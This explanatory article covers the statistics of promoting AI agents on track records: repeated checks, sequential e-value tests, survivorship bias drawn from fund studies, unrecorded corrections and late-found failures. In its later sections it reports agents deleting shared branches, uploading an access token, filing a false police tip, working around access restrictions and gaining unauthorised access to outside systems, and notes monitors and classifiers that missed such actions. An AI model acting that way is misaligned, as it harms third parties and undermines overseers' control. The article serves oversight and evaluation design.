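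Under the rule that promotes any agent with at least 48 successes in 50 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is exactly 90 per cent passes in 11 per cent of windows. If the organisation checks ten separate windows, the chance that the agent passes at least once is 69 per cent, and with twenty it is 91 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 85 per cent has a 25 per cent chance of passing at least once in twenty windows, the same as the chance that at least one of twenty such agents passes when each is tested once.

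A demand for a streak looks stricter. An agent at 90 per cent has only a 4 per cent chance of getting its next 30 tasks right, so a single attempt at "30 successes in a row" is a reasonable test. But the count usually restarts after each failure, and the agent can try again indefinitely. If p is the true success rate and k the length of the streak, the average number of tasks before the agent completes one is

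(1 − pᵏ) / ((1 − p) × pᵏ).

An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks (p = 0.9) needs about 226 tasks on average to reach 30 successes in a row (k = 30). At ten tasks a day, it would be promoted in a little over three weeks without having improved. An agent that succeeds on 85 per cent of tasks needs 867 tasks on average.

The streak rule amounts to a rolling window of 30 tasks that moves forward one task at a time. If the organisation instead divided the log into separate blocks of 30 and waited for a perfect block, the agent at 90 per cent would need 708 tasks on average, about three times as many as with the rolling window. AWS's 50-action score also uses a rolling window, whereas Weber and Taneja use rolling windows only for monitoring.

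One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and apply a Bonferroni correction. With ten windows of 50 tasks, the agent would then have to succeed on all 50 tasks in at least one window. An agent with a true success rate of 95 per cent, which deserves promotion, would do so only 55 per cent of the time. A single test on all 500 tasks, with the same 5 per cent error rate, would pass that agent more than 99 per cent of the time, because it pools results that the ten small tests use separately.

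If nobody knows how many checks there will be, the organisation can give each check a smaller share of the permitted error than the one before. Sun and colleagues' method weights round t by 1/(t(t+1)), and these weights never add up to more than one, however many rounds there are. If an organisation divided a 5 per cent error this way, the first check would get 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth less than 0.05 per cent, so by the tenth check hardly any agent could pass on a short record.

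*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured what happens without a correction for repeated checks. Small language models repeatedly edited their own instructions and kept any edit that scored higher on the same 40 problems. Their answers were somewhat random, and no large improvement was available. They still kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and a separate check found no real benefit in 72 to 100 per cent of those edits. The smallest model ended about five points less accurate than it began.

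### Tests that stay valid whenever one stops

An organisation can design a test to be checked after every task. The test works as a bet against the claim that the agent does not qualify. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money, stakes some of it on each task, and gains when the agent succeeds. The terms are fair if the agent's true success rate is exactly 90 per cent and unfavourable to the bettor if it is lower. The organisation promotes the agent if the bettor's money ever reaches 20 units.

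In a fair game, someone who starts with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a player who always stopped at 20 would end with more than 1 unit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. This is Ville's inequality. The limit covers the whole future of the game, so it holds however often someone checks the player's total.

The running total is a test martingale, a quantity that can never be negative and whose expected next value equals its present value if the agent is exactly at the bar. Its value when someone stops is an e-value. For a success rate, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that one way of betting reproduces a classical test from the 1940s. Let p₀ be the rate the agent has to beat and p₁ the rate a good agent might have. Then multiply the total by

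- p₁/p₀ after each success,
- (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after each failure.

With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.95, a success multiplies the total by 1.056 and a failure halves it. If the true rate is 90 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. An agent with 48 successes in its first 50 tasks has a total of 1.056⁴⁸ × 0.5², or about 3.4, which is some evidence in its favour but far below 20. With 45 successes, the total would be 0.36. The organisation can continue from either total, and the earlier failures still count.

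This protection requires more tasks. An agent that never fails needs 56 successes to reach the threshold of 20, compared with 29 in a test planned for exactly 29 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 95 per cent needs about 180 tasks on average, though a few such agents will need more than 400. An agent at 92 per cent meets the requirement but has only about a 40 per cent chance of ever passing, because a bet designed for 95 per cent tends to lose money on it. If the organisation runs 40 such tests at once and wants to keep the family-wise error rate at 5 per cent, it has to raise the threshold from 20 to 800. An agent at 95 per cent then needs about 400 tasks on average.

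The choice of bet affects how long a good agent takes to pass, but not the error rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* simulated 8,000 agents that were exactly at a bar of 80 per cent, each with 500 tasks, and tried six sizes of bet. The highest rate of false passes was 4.7 per cent. The average time for a good agent to pass ranged from 15 tasks with the best bet to 404 with the worst. Organisations that don't know how good their agents are can spread the starting money over several bets, which limits the delay from a bad choice.

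*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) applies the same method to drug approval. A company decides after each trial whether to run another, and the regulator multiplies the trials' e-values together. The limit on false approvals holds even though the company, which wants approval, chooses when to continue. This is useful for promoting agents because a team that wants its agent promoted is in much the same position. E-values are also easy to combine across agents. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses them partly because they remain valid under any dependence between the tests, whereas ordinary p-values often fail when the results determine when a test ends.

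The guarantee from valid stopping holds only if an unqualified agent's chance of success on the next task, given everything so far, is never above the bar. Correlated tasks can break this condition. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives an extreme case in which one coin toss decides the outcome of every task. The agent succeeds half the time on average, which is exactly the bar, but it has a 50 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. Counting each action within a task as a separate success, or a long run of unusually easy work, could cause a milder version of this problem.

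A pass also never expires on its own. In one check of the software, an agent passed at its fourteenth task and then failed 340 times in a row, but its certificate stayed in force. This is consistent with the statistical guarantee, which covers only the chance that an agent ever passes wrongly. An organisation therefore needs a separate rule for demoting agents.

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how good agents tend to be, and updates it using the results. The updated belief depends only on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping, so some statisticians think that stopping rules don't matter at all. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes this view of language model evaluation. Using the whole record also avoids the worst fault of the window rules, which discard old failures. But the Bayesian approach doesn't limit how often an agent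 at exactly 90 per cent will pass, and if the prior is too generous, repeated checking gives the organisation more opportunities to act on the error. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that its stopping decisions may fail if the model changes during the evaluation or if earlier results influence the choice of test items.

### A robot-training loop that refused a lead

*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) studied these problems in a system where a language model manages the training of robot-control software. The model repeatedly changes the training, tests the new version on simulated household tasks and decides whether to promote it. Each test normally consists of 100 attempts, or episodes.

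In one campaign of 27 rounds, a version scored 63 per cent in an early round and became the champion, and no later version beat it. In repeated tests totalling 1,200 episodes, the champion succeeded 56.5 per cent of the time. Yu calculates that the best of 27 readings at this noise level would be 9.8 points too high on average, close to the 9.9 points given by the formula SE × m(N).

Yu then simulated 200,000 comparisons between two versions that were equally good, allowing a decision after every 100 episodes up to 1,200. An ordinary significance test, checked at each point, made a false promotion in 16.1 per cent of cases, about three times the intended 5 per cent. Yu also measured how often other rules would detect a version that was truly 8 points better:

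| Rule | False promotions | Detects a true 8-point gain | Average episodes to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lead of 12 points | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| Ordinary test, checked repeatedly | 16.1% | not given | not given |
| E-value test | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Sequential test averaging over several effect sizes | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

The valid sequential tests found the real gain two to three times as often as the fixed lead, but they used seven to nine times as many episodes. That may be acceptable in a simulator. If a human had to review each episode, many organisations would probably prefer the fixed lead, even though it would miss most improvements of this size.

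The gate was also used for a real promotion decision in a separate training run. The champion had a recorded score of 48 per cent and the challenger had 53, but the gate did not promote the challenger. When Yu retested both with new random seeds, each scored 46 per cent, so the five-point lead had probably been luck.

Preventing false promotions did not make the system good at choosing versions. Yu tested all eight saved versions from that run and compared ways to select one. Taking the last version gave 60 per cent success on tasks not used for selection. The e-value gate reached 53.9 per cent, and the strictest gate, which required a 12-point lead, reached 50.0. The versions that did best on the selection tasks were not the best on the other tasks, so more testing of the same kind barely helped. Yu points out that a run that keeps improving most favours taking the last version, and that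 the result might reverse for a run that got worse near the end.

The low error rates also depended on testing both versions from the same starting conditions. When each version had its own random disturbance in Yu's simulation, false promotions rose to between 12 and 50 per cent for every test that counted individual episodes, including the e-value test. A comparison of two agents tested in different weeks on different work could easily have the same problem.

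### A release gate that checks each version once

Even a single check can let many bad versions through. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for systems that answer questions by looking up documents. The gate estimates the probability that a new version is worse than the old one by more than 3 percentage points. In its stricter setting, it sends a version to human review if that probability reaches 40 per cent and blocks it at 80 per cent.

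Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 releases at each of five test sizes, from 20 to 200 items. When the new version was truly 5 points worse, a naive rule that compared only the two observed rates promoted it 29.3 to 41.8 per cent of the time. The stricter gate promoted it 22.2 to 35.1 per cent of the time. A more lenient setting, with review starting at 50 per cent, did no better than the naive rule, promoting it 29.8 to 43.9 per cent.

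The stricter gate also held back 24 to 49 per cent of versions that were neither better nor worse. With 20 items, it promoted 71.5 per cent of versions that were truly 5 points better, while the naive rule promoted 76.7 per cent. Such modest protection is to be expected from a gate that promotes whenever the estimated risk is below 40 per cent.

These figures are for one attempt. If a team resubmitted the same bad version with new test data each time, the best of those rates would rise from 22.2 per cent to 53 per cent over three attempts. To prevent this, the gate would need to count attempts or carry forward the evidence from earlier ones.

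### Several good readings in a row

A common response is to require more than one good result. Suppose an agent must score at least 48 out of 50 in three separate windows in a row. For the agent at exactly 90 per cent, the chance of passing at some point in twenty windows falls from 91 per cent to about 2 per cent. The rule is also easy to explain, but it makes good agents wait much longer. An agent with a true success rate of 95 per cent needs about 580 tasks on average to pass, compared with 93 when one good window is enough.

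*ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific work, has a similar safeguard against lucky passes. A change to an agent must improve a minimum number of individual test episodes. In its two-episode example, a helpful change has a 50 per cent chance of improving each episode and a 10 per cent chance of harming it. The change passes 65 per cent of the time under the simple rule, which has no such minimum, and 25 per cent of the time when both episodes must improve.

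The protection depends on the readings covering separate tasks. If the organisation checks a rolling window of 50 tasks after every task, three readings in a row share 48 outcomes. Once an agent that succeeds at 90 per cent of tasks passes with 48 successes, it has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding at its next two tasks and so passing the next two readings. Those readings therefore add little protection. AWS's requirement that an agent hold its score for an entire window is better in this respect, because the first and last readings have almost no actions in common.

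*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) studies a design that gives an agent one of six levels of authority based on a readiness score, which combines estimates of the agent's trust, stability and risk. The agent moves up one level when three consecutive readings of the score are at least 0.05 above the top of the range for its current level. A fall of more than 0.10 between two readings can lower its authority immediately.

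The study tested the policy on 100 simulated histories and varied the number of readings from two to four. After a period of poor performance, agents regained their first level of authority after an average of 9.5 intervals with two readings, 10.7 with three and 11.7 with four. The extra readings delayed this recovery, but the study did not measure whether they prevented false promotions.

There is reason to doubt that requiring three qualifying readings in a row would prevent many undeserved promotions. In the simulation, trust and stability change by small random steps from their previous values, so each reading mostly repeats the last. During stable operation, the readiness score typically moves by about 0.015 between readings, while most bands are 0.15 wide. An agent whose trust estimate has drifted too high will therefore usually still look good two readings later, which makes three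 such readings much closer to one piece of evidence than to three. There is also no limit on how many times an agent can attempt to qualify.

A mistaken promotion could also last a long time, because this policy lowers authority only after a sudden drop in score. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5 to 20 intervals, the policy almost never reacted. Agents kept more authority than their current score supported for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals of poor performance, compared with 0.8 intervals when the drop was sudden. A comparison policy had no rule for sudden drops and required three readings in a row to either raise or lower authority. Under that policy, agents kept excess authority for about 10 intervals on average, whether the decline was sudden or gradual.

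## Agents and failures missing from the record

An organisation can allow for the number of candidate agents or checks only if it knows that number. Often it no longer does, because someone has switched off the weak agents and deleted their logs, or a reviewer has repaired the mistakes before anyone counted them. The remaining entries may all be accurate and still give the wrong success rate.

### Retiring the weakest agents

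Survivorship bias is the distortion that comes from studying only the agents, versions or funds that remain. Suppose an organisation runs many identical agents, each with a true success rate of 90 per cent. Each attempts 50 tasks, and the organisation retires those with fewer than 45 successes. About 62 per cent of the agents stay. Their records average 92.7 per cent, while those of the retired agents average 85.7 per cent. This difference arose by chance, and both groups would average 90 per cent on another 50 tasks, so a manager who concluded from the records that the worse agents had gone would be mistaken.

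Repeating the cull produces longer records with the same error. If the organisation applies the rule after each of four windows of 50 tasks, about 14 of every 100 agents remain, and together they average 92.7 per cent over 2,800 tasks. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so anyone who saw only those 14 logs would think that 2.7 points above 90 per cent was far too much to be luck.

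Culling does help when agents' true rates differ. If half of them have a true rate of 85 per cent and half 95 per cent, the same rule keeps 22 per cent of the first group and 96 per cent of the second. This raises the true average from 90 to 93.1 per cent, but the survivors' records average 94.6 per cent, so they still overstate how good the remaining agents are.

Researchers have studied this problem for decades in investment funds, because poorly performing funds tend to close and many databases then drop them. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 US funds that invested in shares between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 had disappeared by the end of that period. The funds that disappeared did about 4 percentage points a year worse than the survivors, when each fund's return was measured against the average for funds with the same objective.

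The reason a fund left the database mattered. Funds that shut down had trailed the average by 0.45 points a month, and funds that merged into others by 0.19. Another 36 that left for unknown reasons or were removed by the database's managers had done slightly better than average. Similarly, missing agent logs bias a group's success rate mainly when they are lost because of what they contain. Losing the log of an agent whose supplier withdrew the underlying model shouldn't bias the rate much.

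Carhart and colleagues then compared the survivors' average with the average of all funds, for every possible sample of a given length:

| Length of sample | Survivors only (% a year) | All funds (% a year) | Bias (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 20 years | 1.02 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
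| 34 years | 1.30 | 0.24 | 1.06 |

The bias grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several poor years. If survival depended only on the latest year, the bias would be the same for every length, as it is for the agents culled after each window. Suppose a fund closes when its returns over the past two years add up to less than some threshold. For a surviving fund, a return from the middle of its life has been checked twice, once with the year before and once with the year after. The latest return has been checked only once, or not at all if the fund is new. A one-year sample contains only these latest returns, while most returns in a long sample have been checked twice.

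If an organisation retires agents based on their results over several windows, the survivors will have the longer records that people normally trust more, but the older parts of those records will be the most inflated. The survivors will also seem to have got slightly worse in the latest window, even if they haven't changed.

The bias is larger where more funds close. In *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard*, Allen, Cliff and Meerschaert (2018) examined 6,660 hedge funds that reported at least one quarterly return in the ten years to 2016. Only 882 had a complete ten-year record. Ten-year returns are usually calculated from complete records alone, which here meant using 28 per cent of the data. Allen and colleagues instead extended each closed fund's record as if its investors had moved their money into the funds available when it closed. The median annual return fell from 5.7 to 3.8 per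 cent. The return that nine funds in ten exceeded fell further, from a gain of 1.3 per cent to a loss of 3.0 per cent.

An organisation estimating how much harm an agent could do needs to know about the worst outcomes, where missing records matter most. Leaving out failures can also make a survivor look worse than it should. In an example from Allen and colleagues, a fund that returned 8.0 per cent was below the survivors' median of 8.6, but it was exactly average once they included the closed funds. An agent that ranks low among survivors may likewise be better than most of the agents that started.

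### False streaks and false recoveries

Missing records can also make good performance appear to persist over time. By the early 1990s, studies had found that funds with good past performance tended to do well again. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that this could happen without any fund being better than another, if some had more variable returns and the worst performers dropped out of the data. In some of the paper's numerical examples, the effect was strong enough to explain the earlier findings.

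An example with two kinds of agent shows how retiring agents can distort the record. In each window of 50 tasks, a steady agent gets exactly 45 right, while an erratic agent gets either 50 or 40 with equal probability, perhaps because one misreading spoils a whole batch. Both have a true success rate of 90 per cent. If the organisation retires any agent that scores below 45 in a window, all the steady agents and a quarter of the erratic ones survive two windows. In the surviving logs, every agent has the same score in both windows, either 45 or 50, so past success seems to predict future success perfectly. But in the third window the erratic survivors will average 45, the same as the steady agents.

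Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, reran the 1992 simulation. They created 600 funds with equal skill but different variability and removed the worst 10 per cent each year for four years, which left 393. When they split the survivors into good and bad performers, the good ones did better the next year, as in the earlier simulation. When they split the survivors into eight groups, the relationship between one year's rank and the next year's performance was J-shaped, with the bottom group doing better than the groups just above it.

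This happens because funds with extreme results, good or bad, are usually the variable ones. To survive, these funds must also avoid the cull in every other year. Their bad years would be very bad, so the survivors' other years are better than average. Real differences in skill should instead make the line rise all the way. Hendricks and colleagues therefore proposed fitting a curve to the ranks in the two periods and checking whether it starts by falling or rising. With a milder cull of 5 per cent a year, the curve started by rising in fewer than 5 per cent of simulated samples with no real persistence, but in most samples with real persistence.

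The false pattern reverses if survival depends on combined results over several periods. Suppose an organisation retires agents that get fewer than 90 of their last 100 tasks right, over two windows of 50. An agent that got 42 right in the first window can stay only if it gets at least 48 in the second, while one that got 48 in the first can stay with 42. The organisation has retired the agents that did badly twice, so among those left, weak agents seem to recover and strong ones seem to decline. A manager might conclude from the remaining agents' logs that a bad window is nothing to worry about, because every agent that started with one improved.

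Carpenter and Lynch (1999), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, simulated funds whose survival depended on performance in either one period or several. The multi-period rule produced false reversals, even among funds with different variability. The single-period rule produced false persistence, but never as much persistence as studies had recently found in real funds. Carhart and colleagues found less persistence among real funds that survived than among all real funds, which fits a multi-year rule. An organisation therefore can't tell which way its own logs are distorted unless it knows how it decided which agents to retire.

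### The retired agents were partly unlucky

Restoring the retired agents' logs removes the bias in the group's overall success rate but leaves errors in the individual records. In the example of identical agents, the retired agents have an average recorded success rate of 85.7 per cent, but their true rate is 90 per cent. They won't attempt any more tasks, so that average will stay too low. *Reverse Survivorship Bias* (Linnainmaa, 2010) studies the same problem in funds that closed.

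For an agent, let p be the true success rate, T the number of tasks it attempts before it is retired or the period ends, and L its total luck, meaning its successes minus the pT successes it could expect. If the tasks are independent and the retirement rule uses only past results, L averages zero across agents. But each agent's observed rate divides its luck by its own number of tasks, so

expected observed rate = p + cov(1/T, L).

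The covariance, cov, measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Unlucky agents stop early, so they have a low L and a high 1/T, which makes the covariance negative. A retired agent's bad luck is spread over few tasks, so it is diluted less than the good luck of a survivor that goes on to do many more.

Suppose the survivors in the example attempt another 50 tasks. Their average success rate falls to about 91.4 per cent, while the retired agents stay at 85.7 per cent. The average of every agent's success rate is 89.2 per cent, even though no task is missing from the data. If the organisation instead divides total successes by total tasks, it gets 90 per cent on average. Linnainmaa compares this to families that keep having children until they have a boy. Half of all the children are girls, but the average share of girls per family is only 31 per cent.

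Linnainmaa estimated the effect on alpha, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain, using 2,599 US funds that started in 1984 or later. The average alpha calculated directly from the records was −0.71 per cent a year, but the estimated true average was +0.05 per cent. More elaborate adjustments for risk widened this 0.76-point gap to between 0.83 and 0.85 points. The effect is about as large as the ordinary survivorship bias in long samples, but in the opposite direction.

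The estimate relies on a model in which a fund's skill never changes. If some managers did get worse before their funds closed, their poor final results were partly due to lower skill. An agent can also get worse after a change to its model or tools, so an organisation shouldn't assume that every retired agent was only unlucky.

Retired agents' records still matter because teams use them as a baseline. If a team retires a version with a record of 85.7 per cent but a true success rate of about 90 per cent, an equally good replacement will probably succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The team may then credit the new version with a gain of more than four points and cite this as a reason for giving it more autonomy.

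### Records that begin in private

Fund companies can also choose which track records the public sees. In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) studied companies that start several funds privately and later open some of them to investors. During incubation, the funds did 3.5 per cent better than other funds after adjusting for risk, but the advantage disappeared once they opened. The Darden School of Business article *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns* describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30 per cent. After that fund opened, investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its performance was mediocre.

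This is the winner's curse again, but outsiders can't correct for it because they don't know how many funds there were. A company buying an agent is in the same position if the supplier shows it only the pilot that went best. Developers who test private variants on a leaderboard and publish the best one create a similar problem.

Evans found that the bias disappeared after excluding young funds, or after ignoring returns from before a fund had a ticker, the code under which the market quotes it. Excluding small funds didn't remove the bias. An organisation could likewise leave out the trial that led it to adopt an agent, and count only tasks from the day of that decision.

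Evans (2009) found in *Does Alpha Really Matter?* that fund companies were more likely to open incubated funds with higher total returns and to close established funds with lower total returns, but that risk-adjusted returns made no difference to either decision. Total returns partly reflect conditions outside a manager's control. An organisation that compares agents by their raw success rates in pilots may similarly choose the one that happened to get the easiest tasks.

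Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds that opened had underperformed during incubation, and that companies tended to launch such funds in categories that attract a lot of money. Starting in private therefore doesn't prove that a record is inflated, but it is a reason to ask what happened to the other candidates.

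*Star Creation* adds that some companies subsidised their incubated funds and withdrew the subsidy after selling them to the public. The high returns were real, but they came partly from support the funds later lost. Agents often get similar support during a pilot, when engineers watch them closely and people correct their work.

### Failures that a reviewer repaired

Suppose an agent fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and reviewers fix 70 per cent of those failures without recording the fixes. Only 3 tasks in 100 end badly, so the logged success rate is 97 per cent. If the organisation then decides that the agent no longer needs review, the success rate falls to 90 per cent, even though the agent is as good as it was before.

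If f is the agent's failure rate and c the share of failures that reviewers silently correct, then

logged success rate = 1 − f × (1 − c).

Very different agents can produce the same log:

| Agent's true success rate | Failures silently corrected | Success rate in the log | Bad outcomes per 1,000 tasks after review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 97% | 50 |
| 90% | 70% | 97% | 100 |
| 80% | 85% | 97% | 200 |
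| 70% | 90% | 97% | 300 |

More data won't distinguish these cases. With 10,000 tasks, the organisation could estimate the 97 per cent figure to within a fraction of a percentage point, but it would still be measuring the agent and its reviewers working together. Better reviewers make the problem worse because they fix more of the agent's mistakes, which makes it seem ready to work without them sooner.

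A promotion rule that counts corrections, like the one in *The Digital Apprentice*, avoids this if reviewers record every correction, but they may not. Someone who rewrites two sentences of a draft reply before sending it could easily regard that as ordinary editing. And if a reviewer notices only 3 of the same agent's 10 failures in every 100 tasks, the correction rate is 3 per cent and the other 7 failures reach customers.

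### Approvals that carry little information

Many agents ask for permission before acting, and an organisation could use the approvals as a track record. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later figure, from August 2026, was 97 per cent. The increase could mean that the agent had become more reliable or that users were looking less closely.

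An approval is evidence about an agent only if the user is less likely to approve bad actions than good ones. Suppose a careful user approves 98 per cent of good actions and 20 per cent of bad ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the action was good by about five. If a tired user approves 93 per cent of actions whether they are good or bad, even a thousand approvals provide no evidence about the agent.

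Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases where its agents went further than users intended. In one, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository because it misunderstood an instruction. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. To test the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic collected 52 real actions of this kind. The classifier let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

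The 52 cases are themselves a selected sample, because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They exclude any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed. Such actions may well be harder for a classifier to catch too, in which case it would miss more than 17 per cent of all dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

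### Tasks that people never hand over

Users also decide which tasks an agent gets. Their choices affected a study by METR (2026) of how much AI tools speed up experienced software developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. When METR asked, 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to tasks that would take 20 hours by hand.

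In this study, AI made returning developers an estimated 18 per cent faster and new ones 4 per cent faster, though neither estimate ruled out no effect. METR's study from early 2025 had found that AI made developers 19 per cent slower. METR believes the new figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing tasks are those where developers expected AI to help most.

In an organisation's own log, the same behaviour would push the result the other way. People who can choose will give the agent the tasks they expect it to do well and do the rest themselves. Some developers told METR that they attempted different types of tasks with AI agents to use the tools' strengths.

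Suppose an agent succeeds at 97 per cent of routine tasks and 70 per cent of difficult ones, and 30 per cent of a team's work is difficult. If the agent did everything, it would succeed 88.9 per cent of the time. But if the team delegates all the routine tasks and only a fifth of the difficult ones, the logged success rate will be 94.9 per cent, even with accurate records and no luck on the agent's part. The rate will fall by six points when the organisation starts sending the agent all the work automatically.

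This bias arises only if people can predict what an agent will do well, and they may be poor at it. METR found in its earlier study that developers' estimates of how much AI sped them up could be quite unreliable. If a team's guesses are no better than chance, its choices won't inflate the record. An organisation can check for this bias by giving the agent a random sample of the tasks that people would have kept and having a human review the results.

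Developers also choose which finished work enters the record. A convenient measure of a coding agent is the fraction of its pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that maintainers accept. But a developer who sees that the agent's code is bad may discard it without opening a pull request, and the acceptance rate then leaves out the worst attempts.

Abandoned sessions leave a similar gap. Suppose that out of 1,000 sessions, 820 succeed, 50 fail and users abandon 130. If the organisation ignores the abandoned sessions, the success rate is 94 per cent. Counting them all as failures gives 82 per cent, and counting them all as successes gives 95. Ignoring them amounts to assuming that they would have gone as well as the others, which puts the observed rate near the top of the possible range. But people give up more often when things are going badly. In METR's study, some developers were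 less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Software can also end sessions. In the automatic mode that Anthropic describes, Claude Code stops and turns to the user after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, it ends the process. An organisation that files such a run as "incomplete" and drops it from the success rate would exclude a run that stopped because the agent kept attempting actions that the classifier blocked.

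### Failures found months later

Some failures enter the record long after the agent has been credited with a success. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that involved making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police website, it submitted a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam.

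Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some in which models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, where a model that can't complete a task as given works around the obstacle instead of stopping. If the workaround succeeds, a log that records only whether the agent finished the task could count the case in the agent's favour.

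A more serious group of incidents took longer to find. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the models did. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

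Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident for about seven months before anyone noticed the failure in it. A complete record therefore depends on recognising failures as well as storing transcripts. Automatic reviewers can miss failures too. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, it found that they would have missed one of the incidents because the reasoning led them to conclude that the model was working in a simulation.

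Delays of this kind make an agent's recent work look better than its older work. Suppose an agent consistently fails at 10 per cent of tasks, and people notice half of the failures at once and the other half two months later. The recorded failure rate will be about 5 per cent in the latest window and 10 per cent in windows more than two months old. *The Digital Apprentice* requires the correction rate to be falling, and the delay makes it easier for an agent to meet this requirement without improving. With 50 tasks per window, this agent would meet it about 78 per cent of the time if the newer window were missing half of its failures, compared with 43 per cent if both windows were complete.

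One remedy is to count a task only after serious failures would usually have appeared. This delays promotion, and the organisation has to know how long that takes. Alternatively, it can compare two windows by counting only the failures found within, say, a week of each task. Both success rates will then be too high, but the comparison between them will be fair.

### What a complete log would hold

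The log should list every candidate agent, including those that never got beyond a private trial, and give the date and reason for each retirement. Each new version should link to the versions it replaced, so that changing an agent's name or prompt doesn't erase its failures. The log should also record which version did each task, since an agent's success rate may combine the results of several versions.

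The organisation should create a task's entry when it assigns the task, before anyone knows the result. An abandoned run then leaves an entry with no outcome, so it can still be counted. METR's developers also had to list their tasks in advance, but they could still withhold tasks from the list. To detect that kind of selection, the organisation needs at least a rough count of the work people kept for themselves, by type and difficulty.

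Each entry should separate the agent's original output from the version that was finally used. Comparing the two reveals corrections that reviewers didn't think worth reporting. Recording whether anyone reviewed the output also helps, because a lack of corrections is little evidence that the output was right if nobody checked it. Outcomes should stay open to revision, and each entry should store the date of the task separately from the date when someone found the failure.

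All this takes time and storage, and some of the records will be incomplete. Carhart and colleagues gathered data from many sources and still found no return data for 53 of the 725 funds that had disappeared, often because the funds were too small to appear in any publication. An organisation with limited resources could keep basic entries for every task and examine a random sample in detail. A random sample of 200 carefully checked tasks is usually better evidence than 10,000 entries in which failures were recorded only if someone happened to notice them.

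Even a complete log ends when an agent is retired. Carpenter and Lynch found that when some investment funds are better than others, the loss of poor performers changes the measured persistence of performance, even if researchers have all the data from before the funds closed. Nobody knows how those funds would have done afterwards. An organisation can find this out for AI agents by letting some retired ones keep working on copies of live tasks, without permission to act on the results.

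## Do winning fund managers keep winning?

Thousands of investment funds publish their returns, and investors move money into those that have done well. Researchers can follow the same funds for years afterwards to see how well a track record predicts later returns. If high returns come from ability, this year's best funds should often be among next year's best too, a pattern called performance persistence. The best funds should do no better afterwards than the rest if their high returns came from luck.

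### The S&P scorecard

*U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* (Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, 2026) ranks actively managed US funds against others of their type by their return in each calendar year. Its database includes funds that have since closed. A fund passes the test if it stays in the top half, or the top quarter, every year. If the rankings were random, half of the top-half funds would still be in the top half after one year, and 6.25 per cent would have stayed there every year after four.

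These are the results for funds that invest in large US companies, known as large-cap funds:

| Years after the first | Expected by chance | Top half in 2021 (334 funds) | Top half in 2023 (338 funds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58.7% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.9% | 49.4% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.1% | – |
| 4 | 6.25% | 4.5% | – |

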